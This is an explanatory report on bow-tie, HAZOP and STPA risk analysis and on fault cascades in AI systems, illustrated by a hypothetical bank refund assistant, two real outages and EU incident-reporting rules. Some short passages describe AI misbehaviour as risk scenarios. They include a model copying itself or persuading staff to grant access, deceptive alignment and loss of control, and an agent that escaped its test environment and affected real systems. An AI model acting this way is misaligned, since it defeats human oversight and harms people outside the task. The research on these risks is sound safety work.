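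Drawing the diagram may not reveal new threats. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, caution that a bow-tie often records what people already know. One solution is to search for threats with another method first. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) uses HAZOP this way for the gates that release water from a dam. The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", in the 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each signal or quantity in a system. For example, applying "less" to the measured water level identifies a reading below the true level, which would keep the gates shut while the reservoir rises.

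The same words work on the refund assistant. "More", applied to the amount, gives a refund larger than the fee. "Other than", applied to the account, gives a payment to the wrong customer. It would have helped the bank to record in February that "other than", applied to the policy passage, gives a passage from some other policy, possibly one no longer in force.

DASA's rule that each threat must be sufficient by itself is difficult to apply here, because the March failure required a change of policy, an old document in the store and a search that ignored dates. When two causes have to combine, DASA advises the analyst to rewrite them as one, for example "the search returns a policy no longer in force". This keeps the diagram tidy, but the box then contains both a data problem and an operations problem, so a reader cannot tell which team should act. A misplaced decimal point in the model's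 draft fits into one box much more easily. Having to combine several conditions into a single threat is therefore an early sign that its cause may not belong to one layer.

DASA suggests describing each consequence by stating the damage and the event that causes it. For example, "€108,000 lost due to refunds the bank did not owe" is more useful than "financial impact". Other consequences of a wrong payment might include a customer's complaint or a duty to report the error to a regulator.

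### Placing the barriers

DASA requires that a barrier work when needed, that someone be able to check its performance, and that it be independent of the cause, top event or consequence it guards against.

A barrier has to act on a problem as well as detect it. DASA rejects "fire detection system" as a barrier because detecting a fire doesn't put it out, but accepts an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires. Similarly, the bank's nightly reconciliation is not a barrier by itself, because it only produces a report. The barrier is the reconciliation together with a person who reads the report and recovers the money.

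To illustrate independence, DASA gives the example of a system that runs on engine power and so cannot protect against engine failure. The second model has this weakness only when the threat is a wrong passage, since it can still catch a wrong amount.

The last step is to add the conditions that weaken each barrier. Many bow-tie users call them escalation factors, and DASA calls them defeating factors.

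| Barrier | How it detects and acts | Condition that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Compares the draft with the passages and blocks a mismatch | A new version of the model lets more errors through |
| Spending limit | Sends any refund above €200 to staff | Managers raise the limit during a busy month |
| Reconciliation and recovery | Compares payments with account entries, after which staff recover the money | Software copies the account entry from the payment, so both contain the same error |

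A weakening condition cannot cause the top event by itself. If managers raise the limit and every proposal is correct, no wrong payment follows. DASA recommends using these conditions sparingly and never adding conditions to other conditions, because the diagram otherwise soon becomes unreadable.

### Putting numbers on the diagram

Suppose the language model sometimes drops a decimal point, so that a fee of €12.50 becomes a proposed refund of €1,250. All figures are illustrative. The model makes 500 such proposals a year, and the second model misses 10 per cent of them, which leaves 50. The spending limit catches every proposal above €200, and staff reject those. It misses the 5 per cent of the 50 that come from fees of €2 or less, so the payment tool accepts 2.5 wrong instructions a year. Reconciliation and recovery miss 20 per cent of these, for instance when someone has copied the wrong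 amount into the account entry. That leaves 0.5 errors a year uncorrected, or one every two years.

If N is the number of wrong proposals a year and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares that the three barriers miss, then:

- wrong instructions accepted = N × m₁ × m₂ = 500 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2.5 a year
- errors left uncorrected = N × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ = 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 a year

The calculation assumes that the barriers miss errors independently, so that the spending limit misses 5 per cent of the errors that get past the second model, just as it misses 5 per cent of all errors. This could easily be false. A refund of €150 looks more believable than one of €1,250, so the second model might miss all 25 of the errors that come from small fees, along with 25 of the other 475. The overall miss rates would still be 10 per cent for the second model and 5 per cent for the limit, but half of the 50 errors that reached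 the limit would be below €200. The payment tool would then accept 25 wrong instructions a year instead of 2.5. If reconciliation still missed a fifth of them, 5 would stay uncorrected.

To drop the assumption, the analyst has to measure each barrier only on the errors that got past the earlier ones. This also applies to barriers that fail together for a shared reason.

Each miss rate also applies to only one threat. An analyst who applied the miss rates for decimal-point errors to the outdated policy would expect 9 of the 9,000 wrong refunds to get past all three barriers (9,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20). In fact, all 9,000 did, because none of the barriers could detect errors caused by an outdated policy.

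Even a careful calculation gives only a rough answer. *Limits to bow-tie quantification*, in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, advises treating the results as orders of magnitude and considers a probability such as 7.56 × 10⁻⁵ too precise to mean much. If each of the bank's three miss rates could be half or double the estimate, uncorrected errors could occur anywhere from once in sixteen years to four times a year.

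*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well controls work for the most advanced AI models as severely limited. The bank can get better evidence, at least for decimal-point errors, by giving the second model 1,000 drafts with known errors and counting how many get through.

### Bow-ties for AI systems so far

Koessler and Schuett proposed bow-ties for AI in 2023, in a review of risk assessment methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind could borrow from other industries. In one of their examples, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The causes include the model having access to training software or spare hardware, or persuading people to give it access. The barriers on the left restrict access for the model and the people who work with it. The consequences on the right are that the company might be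 unable to switch off every copy or tell whether it had found them all. The barriers on that side include automatic detection of copies and a response plan. A second example concerns customers who get round a model's usage limits. Both examples sketch what a company might draw and do not analyse a real incident.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains a more recent example. The top event is that a human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent. The threats include rapid self-improvement and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The barriers before the top event include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting a model's inner workings. Those after it include an international shutdown protocol and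 human oversight.

The example is only one entry in a table of methods and would need work before anyone relied on it. Red teaming and interpretability tools detect problems but do not stop them, so under DASA's rules they are only half of a barrier. Human oversight is an odd choice for the right-hand side, because barriers there have to work after the top event, which in this case is humans losing control.

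For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and had each draw a bow-tie for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were themselves language models or agents. One developer had added a validator agent, much like the bank's second model, to check whether another agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended, but the validator could not always tell. Another developer described such a control as "another point of failure". The developers all worked at one company and were reporting their own experience, so the figures don't show how often these controls fail. They do suggest that a second model, listed as a barrier, provides much less assurance than a relief valve.

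Aviation specialists have been more sceptical. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) reports on a two-day workshop that the UK Civil Aviation Authority held in September 2024. Twenty-one people from a European research project tried the method on planned uses of AI, including predicting unstable landing approaches and assisting air traffic controllers. They found it useful for conventional risks but concluded that it was not appropriate for higher levels of automation, because it could not represent systems that learn or behaviour that emerges from people and machines working together. They suggested alternatives such as STPA. The authority's own experts have not reviewed or endorsed the recommendations.

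None of these four works measured whether drawing a bow-tie makes an AI system safer, or whether it reveals faults that another method would miss.

### When safeguards obstruct each other: the 2021 Facebook outage

More barriers in a bow-tie diagram do not always mean more safety. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is an example, although the failed system was not an AI. All the company's services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, were unavailable for about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, reconstructed the events from Facebook's public posts and an account by the internet company Cloudflare.

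An engineer sent a faulty update to the routers that carry Facebook's internal traffic, and the program that checks updates did not catch it. The company's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could then no longer find their own address. A safety rule therefore withdrew the servers from the internet, and other computers could no longer find Facebook's sites. Engineers could have repaired the fault remotely, but according to Arnaboldi and Aspinall, a security response had disabled remote access, so the engineers had to go to the servers in person.

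Their bow-tie has the DNS server going down as its top event. They express the left-hand side in logic, using an INHIBIT gate that lets a cause through only if its barrier fails:

- server down = (faulty update AND NOT update check) AND (DNS cannot find its address AND NOT DNS check)

Arnaboldi and Aspinall add a second branch for a hypothetical attacker, taken from earlier research, because an attack could also bring down the same server. The right side of the diagram shows two responses. Staff can log in remotely and repair the server, or switch off remote login to keep an attacker out. Arnaboldi and Aspinall call these measures antagonistic because carrying out one makes the other impossible, and they join them with an "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both. Staff therefore need to know whether they are dealing with a fault or an attack before they choose.

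The formula fits the left-hand side less well. Read literally, it requires the DNS check to fail before the server goes down. But Arnaboldi and Aspinall define that check as the rule that withdrew the servers, and that rule helped take Facebook offline by working as its designers intended. A bow-tie has no natural place for a safeguard that contributes to a loss by working correctly, as this one did and as the reactor computer did when it left its controls as they were. Arnaboldi and Aspinall acknowledge that their diagram is incomplete and that they drew it after the event.

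The bank could face a similar conflict. If thousands of small refunds look like fraud, security staff might freeze the payment tool and the affected accounts, which would prevent other staff from reversing the refunds. An analyst can mark the two responses as conflicting on the bow-tie, but the bank still has to decide in advance who chooses between them.

### Is the picture too simple?

Critics of the bow-tie mostly object to its assumptions about how accidents happen. Koessler and Schuett warn that it assumes a linear path from cause to consequence and ignores interactions among causes, consequences and controls. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, in which each company's behaviour changes the others'. Leveson includes bow-ties among the tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

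People usually defend the bow-tie as a communication tool. The UK Ministry of Defence values it because non-specialists can follow it, and suggests using it where nobody needs to quantify the risk. It concedes that the diagram gives no way to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* also finds the diagram useful for operators, plant managers and regulators, but adds that it can mislead them. Readers who see separate boxes will tend to assume that the barriers fail independently, and the traditional procedure does not require the analyst to check whether they do.

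The defence is convincing when people use the diagram to prompt questions. In a meeting about the refund assistant, someone might point at the second model and ask what it compares the draft with, which would have been the right question. The defence is much weaker when the bank gives the diagram to its board as evidence that only one error in two years will go uncorrected. The people who benefit most from a simple picture are the least likely to notice what it omits. An analyst can reduce this danger by leaving the annual figure off the diagram unless tests support the miss rates.

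Sharing the diagram can also create a security risk. Koessler and Schuett note that some bow-ties contain information that an attacker could exploit, so a company may have to restrict access to a diagram even though it was meant to be shared.

### What a control structure adds

A barrier on a bow-tie is a box with no owner. Somebody has to set it up, change it when conditions change, and find out when it stops working. A control structure records those relationships, and an analyst can go through the bow-tie one barrier at a time to fill them in:

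| Barrier | Who maintains it | How they would learn that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Staff, who write its instructions | They would not, because nobody checks a sample of the drafts it approves |
| Spending limit | Managers, who set the amount | The payment tool's log lists refunds above the limit but does not identify wrong ones below it |
| Reconciliation and recovery | Managers, who receive the nightly report | They might not, because a report with no mismatches looks the same whether the payments were right or the comparison has stopped working |

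The right-hand column explains how three barriers could be in place for six weeks without anyone learning that they were letting wrong refunds through.

A control structure can also represent timing. Alongside their bow-tie, Touzet and colleagues give an STPA example about releasing a large language model. An automated "policy engine" approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human override comes too late. A bow-tie would probably show the engine and the override as two barriers in a row. The STPA version records what each controller did wrong, including the human's delay, and an engineer can then ask what information reached the human and when.

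In the IBM interviews, 15 of the 35 developers described having limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be outside their job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness in its code. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool, so the agent's developers had to look for workarounds. Ten of the 35 struggled to assess risks, sometimes because they could not reliably tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and therefore could not tell whether a control was working.

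The correct answer is usually known at the bank, so staff could add the missing feedback with little effort. Each week they could disconnect the payment tool, send a few drafts with deliberate errors through the second model, and report any it approved to whoever writes its instructions. At least one of these drafts should follow an outdated policy and come with the outdated passage. The second model would approve that draft every time, which would show staff that the bank needed a different barrier against that threat.

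## Tracing a fault through operations and data

A bow-tie diagram shows which barriers an error got past, but not how the error changed as it passed them. In March, an outdated document led to a draft, the draft led to a payment, and the payment led to a matching entry in the bank's accounts, which looked like evidence that all was well. In such a cascade, the effect of one component becomes an input or condition for the next, and grows or changes as it spreads. An investigator usually finds the last form of the fault first and has to work backwards.

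### How a fault leaves the model

A wrong sentence in a draft does the bank no harm until a person or a program acts on it. This happens most simply when the next program treats a guess as a fact. Suppose the bank repairs the search so that it picks the policy by the date of the charge, which it takes from the language model's summary of the claim. A customer's record shows a charge on 02/03. In Europe that means 2 March, but the language model reads it the American way and writes 3 February, so the search returns the old policy. A member of staff might have queried the date, but the search program receives it with no sign that it began as a guess.

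A handoff can also fail when each component is correct by its own conventions. If the language model gives amounts in cents and the payment tool expects euros, a 90-cent fee becomes a €90 refund, well under the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, treats the two problems separately. It lists misread messages and faulty handoffs as miscoordination, and errors, wrong beliefs, sensitive data and malicious instructions that travel from agent to agent as propagation. Fixing the date requires a more reliable source, while fixing the amount only requires an agreed unit.

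Once a tool acts, the fault extends beyond text. The bank can correct a wrong message by sending another, but to undo a payment it has to recover money from a customer who may have spent it. The action also changes the records that later components use, as the refunds in March did.

Retries can turn a slow component into a failed one. Suppose the assistant resends a payment request up to three times if it gets no reply within ten seconds, and the bank's app also resubmits an unanswered claim up to three times. One customer can then generate 4 × 4 = 16 payment requests when the payment service is already slow. These requests may also pay the customer twice, because a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed. Engineers usually prevent double payments by giving each claim a number and having the payment service reject repeats.

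An AI agent can overload a service without producing a wrong output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing the service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it, so it has nobody to ask to stop.

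Disclosing a customer's information is harder to reverse than a wrong payment. For example, the search might return another customer's old complaint letter along with the policy, and the draft might quote that customer's name and dispute. The second model would approve the draft because it matches the retrieved passages. The bank can apologise, but the reader will still know the details, and copies will remain in logs that staff and suppliers may be able to open.

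A fault spreads most slowly through stored data. Suppose that staff save well-written replies in the policy store as examples, and that on 10 March someone saves one promising to refund the foreign-currency fee. Later replies can then draw on that wrong answer as a source. The error can also enter training if the bank or its supplier later trains a model on replies that customers accepted. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that errors and biases could compound from one generation of models to the next as their outputs enter public data. People paid to label training data sometimes pass the work to an AI model, which creates the same loop but is harder to see. Training on model outputs is not always harmful, though. Kolt and colleagues point out that such data has been central to the development of reasoning models, so an investigator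 has to show that a particular wrong output was fed back into the system and had an effect.

### Upward, downward and circular cascades

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI service into eleven layers, from hardware and power to agents that plan and act. It describes three patterns in which a fault crosses layers.

| Direction | Lin and Zhang's example | In the refund assistant |
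|---|---|---|
| Upward, from a component to whatever relies on it | A badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train produces false predictions of defects, then needless rescheduling and delays | An outdated document leads to a wrong draft and a wrong payment |
| Downward, from a component to whatever it relies on | Agents that bid in an energy market overburden control software and may destabilise the power supply | Repeated requests from the assistant overload the payment service |
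| Circular | A medical model retrained on its own outputs puts bias into the data, which makes the model worse | A saved reply returns as a source for new replies |

The train, energy and medical examples are illustrations rather than measured incidents. In a companion chapter, *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) add that faults can also spread from agent to agent within one layer. They expect upward cascades to be more likely than downward ones, because the upper layers cannot work unless the lower ones do. This is plausible, but neither chapter includes data on how often cascades occur in each direction.

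Whether a fault moves up or down also depends on how the analyst orders the layers. Lin and Zhang put data above models, so their upward cascade, in which noisy sensor data degrades a model and then causes errors in an application, starts by going down a layer. An investigator can avoid this confusion by ignoring layer numbers and identifying which component relies on which, as in the left-hand column of the table.

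The answer determines where the investigator should look next. In an upward cascade, the useful evidence is in whatever the failing component relied on and what changed there. In a downward cascade, the failing component's own logs may show only that it was too busy, and the explanation is in the demands placed on it from above. A circular cascade is the hardest to deal with, because it continues after the original error is removed. The bank could delete the old policy in April and still pay wrong refunds in May, since the saved reply would supply the same answer. Staff would have to find every copy, which is possible only if each document in the store has a record of where it came from.

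### Do later components correct an error or make it worse?

A rough worst case is easy to calculate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a chain of d agents, each of which uses the previous one's output. If each agent gives a wrong result under attack with probability V₁, and the errors are independent, the probability V_d that the chain's result is wrong has an upper limit:

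- V_d ≤ 1 − (1 − V₁)^d

For ten agents that each have a 5 per cent error rate, the limit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The paper describes the formula as a coarse bound, not a universal law. The true figure may be lower because a later agent can repair an earlier mistake. It can also be higher when the fault comes from outside the chain, because the derivation assumes that the result is right whenever no agent makes an error. In March the refund assistant produced wrong results even though none of its components made an error in that sense.

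In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to planted errors. They built six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate, and ran them on three Qwen language models. The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each question was run once unchanged, as a baseline, and again with an error added either to the input that all the agents shared or to the input of a single agent.

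Accuracy averaged over the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the factual error, and by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The largest model had the best baseline in every arrangement but still lost 21 to 33 points when its agents shared the error. The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the quality of the model. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent for a mesh of agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent for agents that worked in rounds of feedback.

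The small loss of accuracy from an error in one place does not prove that the other agents noticed and corrected the error. They still had the original input, so they may have outweighed the misled agent. The agents in those two arrangements also got most questions wrong before anyone interfered. Even so, the contrast is directly relevant to the bank, whose second model received the same outdated passage as the first. This resembles the condition in which accuracy collapsed. Separately sending the second model a list of the policies in force would have brought the assistant closer to the other condition.

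In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result for invented or unsupported statements. They ran 500 chains of two or three language models on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A scoring system, which used a language model as a judge, split each answer into single claims and compared them with reference facts. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

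Jamshidi and colleagues also followed claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent of them and made 7.3 per cent worse. A further 15.2 per cent disappeared or were overcorrected, meaning that a model distorted or dropped something true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-model chains, so some of the improvement came from leaving content out.

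The fall may also partly reflect a difference between the models, because GPT-5.3 may always have gone first and Llama-3-70B last. GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment equals the average for first answers, and Llama-3-70B's equals the average for third answers, as would happen if the order were fixed. Running the same chains in reverse order would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. In one of the study's baselines, a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 without revision. If those figures are comparable with the chains, revision alone would account for about a third of the improvement.

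Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that teams of agents can amplify errors. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. They counted errors in the record of the agents' steps and scaled the counts so that a single agent scored 1. Teams whose members worked separately scored 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator that checked the work scored 4.4. The agents that worked separately did not exchange messages, so they cannot have misled one another, and their errors reached the result because no agent was in place to catch them.

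These experiments measure different things, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Later components probably correct some errors, particularly when they have information that earlier ones lacked. Neither a second judgment based on the same input nor a large number of unchecked judgments offers much protection. An investigator therefore learns less from the number of components after the fault than from what each of them could check its input against.

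### Harm in one layer, control in another

The bank's loss appeared in its payments, but the control that would have prevented it belonged in the policy store. This kind of mismatch seems to be common. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, contrasts three cases by where the failure entered and who could have controlled it. In the first, the decisive control was over what the system would generate. In the second, it was in the design of the interaction, and a tester who examined outputs one at a time would never have seen the problem. In the third, it was with the institution that deployed the system.

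A single incident can also involve every layer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems without permission. The test's network and oversight lacked the necessary controls, and the people harmed were outside the test.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, assigns each incident to the first layer that could have interrupted it if that layer had worked properly. Under this rule most incidents fall into the layer nearest the agent, because tight permissions or an automatic cut-off could have stopped almost anything. But 68 per cent of those incidents also involved a failure of supervision, and 83 per cent involved a failure in engineering and operations. Neither figure measures how often the harm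 appeared in a different layer from the control, but both suggest that a company that strengthens only the agent's immediate limits will leave other causes in place.

The rule also shows how easy it is to confuse the layer where a failure began with the layer that could have stopped it. The payment tool could have stopped all 9,000 refunds if someone had added a check on the date of each charge, but nobody would say it caused them. Investigators who report "the layer responsible" should say which one they mean.

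### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, four days later.

According to that account, ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they didn't have to query the main database every time. The servers reached the cache through an open-source library, redis-py, over connections that many users' requests shared. Each connection returned answers in the same order as the requests. Suppose a server requested the details of a user named Anna, then cancelled the request after sending it but before reading the answer. Anna's details would stay in the connection, and if the next request on it was for Ben's details, the server would receive Anna's instead.

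Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, and Ben got an error message. Occasionally it was the right type, so the server accepted it and Ben saw information about Anna. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its servers in a way that inadvertently caused a surge in cancelled requests, and the previously obscure bug began to leak users' data.

The fault also put more sensitive data than conversation titles at risk. OpenAI found that payment details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window might have been visible to another user. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a payment card, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers this was. It thought that very few people's details had actually reached anyone, because a stranger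 would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

The mix-up happened in the connection to the cache, not in the main database, and the language model played no part in it. The first fault was in operations, in a library and a server change, and it caused harm by disclosing data. An investigator who began with the model because the product was an AI service would have been looking in the wrong place.

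The server did not check that an answer from the cache belonged to the user who had asked for it. Its design assumed that the next answer belonged to the latest request, and in practice it checked only that the data had the right type. OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that data from the cache matched the user who had requested it. It also improved its logs so that staff could tell when the fault was happening and whether it had stopped. The new checks would also catch other bugs that cause the same mix-up, which makes them a better control than the bug fix alone.

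The account describes the mechanism well but gives little detail about the organisation. It does not explain what the server change was for, who reviewed it, or whether anyone had tested how the servers behaved when many requests were cancelled. A CAST analysis would need those answers to explain why the change was deployed.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a temporary order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, made changes and restored access on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of the leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and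 the Court of Rome annulled it in March 2026.

The leak drew the Garante's attention, but most of the regulator's objections concerned decisions about data and users that OpenAI had made long before the leak. An analyst who attributed the €15 million fine to the library bug alone would be conflating several separate failures because they appeared in the same legal case.

### A record for every interface

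The same method works for any cascade. The investigator stops at each interface, meaning each point where one component passes something to another, and records what passed, what the receiver took for granted, what check existed and how long detection took. For the March refunds, the first three entries look like this:

| Interface | What passed | What the receiver's design took for granted | Check |
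|---|---|---|---|
| Policy store to search | Two policies on the same fee, the old one with no end date | Every document in the store is in force | None |
| Search to language model | A passage from the old policy | The passage applies to this charge | None |
| Language model to second model | The draft and the same passage | Only the draft can be wrong | Comparison of the two |
| Second model to payment tool | A proposed refund of €12 | The bank owes the money | €200 limit |
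| Payment tool to reconciliation | A record of the payment | A payment with a matching entry is correct | Matching of payments and entries |

An investigator can fill in the second column from good logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data through retrieval and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. But logs don't contain assumptions that people didn't know they were making. To fill in the third column, the investigator has to read the design documents, ask the people who built the receiving component, or change one input and see what happens.

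An existing check may also be the wrong kind. Xing and Lin suggest checkpoints between layers, such as one that sends an output to a person when the model's uncertainty is high. That checkpoint might have caught the misread date, but probably not the March refunds, because the old passage was clear and the language model's uncertainty was likely low.

The component whose output looks most wrong may have inherited the error from an earlier one. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and then tried to identify it from the records. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most found the right one 43 per cent of the time. A method that first subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from earlier ones found it 77 per cent of the time. An investigator can apply the same idea without mathematics by reading the table from the top and checking, at each row, whether the receiver introduced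 an error or passed on one it had received.

To measure detection time, the investigator needs the date the fault first crossed the interface and the date somebody noticed it. At the bank, these were six weeks apart in every row. The bank was paying about 214 wrong refunds a day, so each day of delay cost it roughly €2,570, and a check that found the fault after one week would have limited the damage to about 1,500 refunds. The investigator should also identify the earliest visible sign of the fault. At the bank, refunds of this fee did not fall after 1 March, but staff could have spotted this only if someone had written down beforehand that refunds should fall. An alarm for unusual numbers of refunds would not have gone off, because the bank went on paying about as many as it had in February.

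## Regulatory consequences and the regulator's part in the system

The bank's regulators would probably be among the last to learn of a fault, and would learn of it mainly from the bank. A bow-tie diagram shows their orders and fines at the far right, as consequences of the top event. In a STAMP control structure, regulators are controllers near the top that need feedback from the bank. An analyst who draws only the bow-tie will tend to treat regulators as a source of penalties and overlook what they could have prevented.

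### What a regulator controls

A regulator's process model of a bank comes from reports, complaints and inspections, and its control actions are rules, orders, suspensions and fines. For example, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises some AI companies, can order them to give access to their AI systems and explain them, require them to keep data and documents, inspect their premises and fine them. It can also add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, sets out these powers.

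Some regulatory actions change the system as well as punish the company. For example, an order to keep documents would save logs that a supplier might otherwise delete after 30 days.

A regulator's actions can be unsafe in the same four ways as any other controller's. The regulator might fail to suspend an assistant that is leaking data, or suspend a sound one and leave customers waiting for money they are owed. It might also act too late, or lift a suspension before anyone has tested the repair.

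Regulation can contribute to a loss before the regulator knows of any problem. For example, the bank's duty to answer old complaints gave staff a good reason to keep the policy that misled the assistant. A bow-tie diagram that places the regulator only on the right, among the consequences, would omit this contribution. A CAST investigator would record the duty, its purpose, and whether anyone had considered that a search program would read the same document.

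A regulator that depends on the bank for its information has much the same weakness as the second model. Complaints are a more independent source of information. In the Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied, ombudsmen mediate between citizens and the municipality. The city council appoints them and gives them a supervisory mandate, so the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. Complaints don't help when people are unaware they have been harmed, as when a stranger has read a customer's letter without the customer knowing.

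Companies' public filings appear to give regulators little information about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Companies write these filings for investors, so the figures do not show how often they informed other regulators privately.

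### Which duties one leak can start

Suppose a bank's search tool has returned other customers' complaint letters for three weeks, and its assistant has quoted from them in replies to 2,000 customers in two EU countries. The bank may have to report this one fault several times. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, lists five sets of EU rules under which companies report incidents and notes that a company may have to report one event to different authorities.

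Three laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer system failures at banks and other financial firms. The AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

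| Duty | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The bank, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| GDPR, notice to customers | A breach that is likely to put people at high risk | The bank, to the people affected | Without undue delay |
| DORA | A major incident in the bank's computer systems | The bank, to its financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; second report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the second |
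| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | The system's provider, usually to a national authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | The model's developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay |

Under the GDPR, the bank becomes aware of a breach when its staff are reasonably certain that one has happened, so they have a short time to check a customer's first complaint. They don't need to finish investigating within 72 hours, because the bank can send further information later.

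DORA requires more judgement. An incident is generally major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds, such as data loss, effects in two member states, or costs above €100,000. The leak passes the thresholds for data loss and member states, so the bank would have to report it if refunds count as a critical service. The March refunds cost €108,000, above the cost threshold, but nobody had compromised the bank's systems or data, so DORA may not have applied to them.

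If the bank takes six hours to classify the leak as major, its deadlines look like this:

| Time after the bank becomes aware | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | First DORA notice |
| 72 hours | GDPR notice to the authority |
| 82 hours | Second DORA report, if the first went in at hour 10 |
| 15 days | AI Act report, if the assistant were a high-risk system and the duty applied to it |
| About five weeks | Final DORA report |

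The bank must also tell affected customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk, and it should not wait for the 72-hour deadline.

#### Why the AI Act adds little here

The bank is the assistant's provider under the AI Act, even though it bought the language model. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system. It would be one if the bank used it to decide on loans, because the list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

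Even the provider of a loan assistant would probably not have to report serious incidents yet. The July amendments did not expressly postpone the reporting duty, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whatever they left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so until they apply, the reporting duty covers almost no systems.

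Some systems may stay outside the reporting duty for much longer. Except for systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that launched a loan assistant in 2026 could therefore avoid the duty by leaving the design alone, which gives it a reason not to fix a design flaw.

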